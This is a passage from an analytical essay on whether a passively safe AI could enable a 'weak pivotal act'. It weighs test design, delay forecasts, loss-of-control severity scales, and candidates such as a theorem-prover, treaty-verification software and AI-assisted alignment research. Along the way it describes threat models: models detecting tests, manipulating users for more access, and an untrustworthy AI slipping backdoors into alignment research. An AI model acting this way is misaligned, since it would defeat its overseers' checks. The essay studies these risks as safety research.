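A counterexample has to be a system that people could actually build, as Yudkowsky's textbook from the future shows. Suppose a ten-line program prints a stored text that explains how to stop all dangerous AI. The program would be harmless, and it would make a pivotal act possible. It exists in principle if any such text does, but nobody can write it without already knowing the text. The impossibility claim is only about what people can do in practice, so this program isn't a counterexample.

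**People without AI.** Enough people with unlimited time could work through any program by hand, so nothing would ever need AI. The comparison therefore needs a deadline. It also needs to assume the same political support with and without AI. In a discussion in November 2021, Yudkowsky said that even if people solved alignment, he didn't see any of the current owners of big AI laboratories, or their governments, knowingly going along with a pivotal act. A proposer who assumes that governments will cooperate once they have the AI has to ask what the same cooperative governments could do without it.

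The two sides could set the required delay using one of the several time limits already in use, but the year in item 7 is probably too short to be useful. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, more than thirteen years after the proposal's publication in July 2026. It would make sense to report whether a candidate achieves a one-year, ten-year or open-ended delay instead of treating any one figure as correct.

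The forecast also has to include how other people respond. In the 2021 discussion, commenters pointed out that ordinary processors can do much of what GPUs do, and that engineers could study the GPU-melting nanomachines and design chips to fool them. Somebody replied that whoever controlled the nanomachines could act again. Yudkowsky agreed that the difficulty of a pivotal act includes whatever people have to do to stop things from falling apart immediately afterwards. His own GPU-melting example might fail the test if its supporters included only the first day's work in their forecast.

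A vague proposal can hide most of the harm it would do. When Critch suggested a worldwide "immune system" in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Yudkowsky asked whether the plan included using AI drones to kill political leaders who opposed it, and who would control the drones. He said he uses "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such acts are. Before anyone spends time on the rest of a proposal, the judge could require the proposer to say what happens to a country that refuses.

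### Measuring safety

Testers would have to give harmful goals to a copy of the system in a sealed environment, as in the experiments based on Meehl's method. They would also need to measure the results on a scale defined without reference to saving the world.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, offer a scale of this kind. They work at Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior. They grade events in which people lose control of an AI by severity, meaning how many people the event affects and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop. They distinguish three degrees:

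- A *deviation* does some harm, but less than the economic damage at which the US government treats an event as a national one.
- *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage or suffering, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as when humanity becomes extinct.

A passively safe system should be unable to cause anything worse than a deviation. If the test ruled out only strict loss of control, a system that could kill a billion people would pass as long as somebody could eventually stop it, even though it would be far from passively safe.

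The scale describes outcomes, and Stix and colleagues deliberately don't say which abilities lead to which degree of harm, or how likely each scenario is. Testers would have to work that out for each system. A program that only labels satellite photographs can't write an email, so testers could rule out many kinds of harm by looking at how it works. This would be much harder with a general language model.

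Stix and colleagues give more practical advice, which covers where people use a system, what opportunities it has to affect the world, and what its operators authorize it to do. They recommend giving it only the permissions its task requires. This is sensible for anyone running an AI, but it could mislead someone testing for passive safety. A system isn't weak if it is harmless only because nobody connected it to the internet. Testers should therefore give it at least the access that the proposed act requires, and any other access it could obtain for itself. Stix and colleagues warn that a very advanced system might manipulate its users into granting it more access.

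A good record in tests isn't enough for a powerful system. A system with a 1% chance of doing serious harm in each trial would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent trials without doing any (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So at the usual standard of 95% confidence, 300 clean trials rule out only failure rates above about 1%. A 1% failure rate might be acceptable for a system whose worst failure is a burned-out server, but not for one that could kill everybody. Capable models may also detect that they are being tested. Even with good outside access, the verdict in METR's review of Anthropic's models was tentative.

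### Measuring delay

Nobody can run the world twice, so the length of a delay has to come from a forecast. Write *T*₀ for the date when somebody else's AGI could destroy the world if nobody tries to stop it. Write *T*₁ for the date if people do the best they can without the proposed system, and *T*₂ for the date if they also use the system. If the required delay is *d*, the act must take effect before *T*₀, and it must be the case that

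*T*₂ − *T*₀ ≥ *d* and *T*₁ − *T*₀ < *d*

The first inequality means that the delay is long enough. The second means that people couldn't have achieved it without the system.

These inequalities have a loophole. Suppose the required delay is 120 months, people could manage 119 by themselves, and a harmless scheduling program helps them reach 121. The program makes the difference between failing and passing, but contributes only two months. Nobody would call this a solution to the problem of dangerous AI. The two sides could close the loophole by also requiring the system to account for a large share of the delay, for example half:

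*T*₂ − *T*₁ ≥ *d*/2

In this example, the program would then need to add at least 60 months.

A recent decision by Anthropic shows how such a forecast works and how long a year is by comparison. The company won't begin pretraining, the first main stage in making a language model, for its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI companies should slow down, though he considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He explained that Anthropic put off the work by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei calls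 this a very substantial delay, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The effect on the world is much smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model shows dangerous capabilities being delayed by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic is continuing its other research in the meantime, so postponing one training run by 42 days doesn't postpone everything else by as much. The estimated delay is only about 5% to 7% of the postponement, and less than 1% of the year in item 7.

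Anthropic's decision couldn't be a weak pivotal act even if the delay were much longer, because the company didn't need AI to make that decision. Amodei wanted time to make one model safer, and six weeks may be useful for that. He didn't present the decision as a way to stop other builders. The case matters because anyone who counted the weeks of the pause instead of forecasting its effect would have overestimated the delay by a factor of at least fourteen.

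Counting the days can also give an underestimate. Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. If it kept this up throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research, the AI Futures Project estimates that full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A 14-day wait therefore has more effect than a 42-day postponement, because it applies again to every new model. Amodei suggests a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days:

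| Measure | Full automation of AI research comes later by | Automation of nearly all white-collar work comes later by |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait, by law | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

All of these are medians of very wide ranges. For the legal waiting period, the AI Futures Project generously assumed that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Even so, the longest delay in the table is less than half a year. The milestones also aren't the same as somebody's AGI destroying the world, so a judge would need a separate forecast for that.

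Nobody can completely check forecasts of this kind, which is a serious weakness. If a milestone arrives in June 2029, people can see whether the forecasters got that date right, but they can never see when it would have arrived without the act. A judge could ask several groups to forecast independently and give more weight to those that had predicted the dates of earlier milestones well. This wouldn't remove the problem, since a group that is good at predicting actual dates can still be bad at predicting what would have happened without the act.

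The two measurements also have to concern the same system in the same state of the world. Suppose testers think there is a 70% chance that a system is passively safe, and forecasters think there is a 20% chance that it would make a long enough delay possible. The chance that the system is both safe and useful enough could be anywhere from 0% to 20%, and it is 14% only if the two are independent. Yudkowsky would predict that the system will be useful enough only if it turns out to be much more capable than the testers expected, in which case it would also be dangerous. To refute him, somebody has to show that the system would be safe in the cases where it is useful enough.

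### A system that only proves theorems

Azsantosk's post came out two months before *AGI Ruin* and gives a specific plan for using the theorem-prover. People would use it to make perhaps $100 billion by solving well-defined problems in finance, materials science, nuclear energy and other fields. They would spend the money on an international intelligence agency that looked for dangerous AGI research. They would then persuade the researchers to stop, and would support international bans. Azsantosk called an earlier version a stupid plan, hoping that others would improve it.

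Whether the system is safe depends on what it is allowed to output. If it can only output which theorems are provable, as in Arbital's box, it may well be safe, but nobody knows how to use the answers to make $100 billion or stop an AGI project. Azsantosk wants a system with strong abilities in computer science that would help the agency attack widely used forms of cryptography and perhaps find zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws that a program's makers don't know about. Such a system might be able to break into many computers, which Yudkowsky includes among the abilities that make an AI dangerous. To count as a counterexample, it would have to be good enough at finding these flaws to help the agency but too limited to cause a catastrophe by using them.

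One commenter worried that somebody would steal a system worth that much. Azsantosk answered that it would be kept in something like a shielded cage without an internet connection, and that only a state would be likely to succeed in stealing it. Isolating the system is a reasonable security measure, but it doesn't show that the system is weak.

The plan also has trouble meeting the condition that people need AI, because the theorem-prover isn't necessary if money is what's missing. Azsantosk put the annual budget of the NSA, the American agency that intercepts communications, at $10 billion and the CIA's at $15 billion, so $100 billion would pay for both for four years. But Azsantosk also observed that one of the world's richest people could fund such agencies alone for many years. A commenter said that this was two plans, one to make a lot of money and one to save the world with it, and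 that people were more likely to get the money from a billionaire or a government. Azsantosk agreed that this might be the most likely way, and that nobody would have to wait for AI to try it.

Nobody knows whether the agency would delay AGI for long enough. Azsantosk admitted thinking much less about how to stop the research than about how to pay for it. As computers improved, lone geniuses could eventually do dangerous work in their garages unless countries agreed to hold computing power where it was. So the plan eventually depends on an international agreement.

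### AI that helps to verify a treaty

Suppose governments want to ban the most dangerous AI research but don't trust each other to obey. A program searches satellite images and electricity records for hidden data centres and gives inspectors a list of places to visit. Other programs check reports from the chips themselves. People have already drafted an agreement to delay superintelligence, which includes several methods for finding and monitoring existing chips.

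These programs have the best chance of passing the safety test, because they can be very narrow. A program that labels photographs can't plan or talk to anyone. If it had the wrong goals, it could overlook a data centre, but as with the missing deposit in the mineral world, that would be a failure to prevent a catastrophe. A false alarm might be worse, because a government could bomb a site wrongly labelled as a secret data centre and start a war with a country that has nuclear weapons. The proposer would therefore have to specify that the program is used only to choose where inspectors look. But the more the treaty relies on inspectors to correct the program, the more its safety comes from their checks instead of the program's weakness.

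The length of the delay depends on whether countries would sign and obey the treaty. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower progress. The United States isn't nearly that far ahead of China, so Lifland thinks international coordination is probably necessary, and wants to pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the offer is serious. Amodei also wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety, but to keep its export controls. He opposes a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first.

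Better verification would help only if distrust is the main obstacle. Some AI governance researchers doubt this. They find no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute, and they think some problems with verifying limits on advanced AI may have no technical solution. A commenter on Critch's earlier post made a similar point about gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. The commenter said the world has had frightening demonstrations and plenty of ideas for regulation but still hasn't banned this research.

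Barten (2025), in *What an aligned ASI that is about to foom should do*, is more hopeful about persuasion. Barten objects that burning all GPUs wouldn't stop people from making new ones, so the AI would have to suppress humanity forever. He proposes instead that an aligned superintelligence harmlessly show the world what it can do, explain that the next one might be deadly, and switch itself off. People could then choose to regulate AI.

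Barten's proposal isn't a weak pivotal act, because the superintelligence would be safe only if its builders had aligned it. A weak system might spread the same message, but Barten says his organization and many others are already trying to do that. If the message were enough, people wouldn't need the AI. They lack a demonstration that frightens governments into acting, and it isn't clear that a harmless system could provide one.

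To test the treaty, forecasters would estimate the chance of an effective one with human inspectors alone, and then with the programs as well. An increase from 10% to 15% would be worth having, but it would be more like the small improvement in Arbital's card game than the pivotal one. The increase might be large enough if governments were ready to sign and were only waiting for a reliable way to find hidden data centres. This candidate passes the safety test if its makers keep it narrow, but it is still unclear whether the delay would be long enough and whether inspectors could manage without AI. Of the three candidates, it is the most promising for a critic of Yudkowsky to develop.

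### AI-assisted alignment research

A wiki entry also called *Pivotal act* gives the example of using AI to make progress on the full alignment problem faster than people can. Several AI companies hope to do this, so it is the candidate that people are most likely to try.

An AI that does alignment research better than people has the most trouble with safety. It has to understand how training shapes an AI's goals and how an AI might deceive its makers. If it had the wrong goals, it could use this knowledge to give people a method with a hidden flaw, which they would then use to build a much more powerful AI. In one exchange on LessWrong, a reader asked how AI that writes about alignment would lead to a pivotal act. The other participant replied that the key was being able to trust the research not to contain deliberate backdoors. That may be achievable, but it requires the AI doing the research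 to be trustworthy already, and a passively safe system has to be harmless even if it is untrustworthy.

A proposer could avoid this by using narrower tools. A program that labels what the parts of a neural network do, or that checks a proof about a small piece of code, might be safe in Yudkowsky's sense, and people could confirm some of its results. But such tools might not speed up the research enough. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If people would need ten years to solve alignment without AI, a company that used its whole lead for alignment would have to do the research 10 to 20 times as fast. Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough to learn how to align a superintelligence with high confidence, even with AI speeding up the research.

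Success also might not delay anyone else. If a company discovered how to align a superintelligence, *T*₂ might be no later than *T*₀, because a careless competitor could ignore the method and build its own AGI on schedule. The discovery could still be pivotal under Arbital's definition, since it would make a good outcome much more likely. But it would fail the condition in item 7 unless the company persuaded every other builder to use the method or used its aligned superintelligence to stop them. In the second case, the narrow tools would have made a pivotal act possible through a much stronger system.

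Yudkowsky would probably not accept this as a weak pivotal act, since somebody would have to run a system that could kill everyone if the alignment method were wrong. But the wording of item 7 doesn't clearly exclude it. The narrow tools would be passively safe, and they would have made the act possible, because people couldn't have found the method in time without them. The two sides would have to decide beforehand whether the conditions apply only to the first system or also to every system people build with its help. If they apply only to the first, a harmless tool that led to a reliable alignment method could refute the claim, even though people would still have had to align a powerful AGI to survive.
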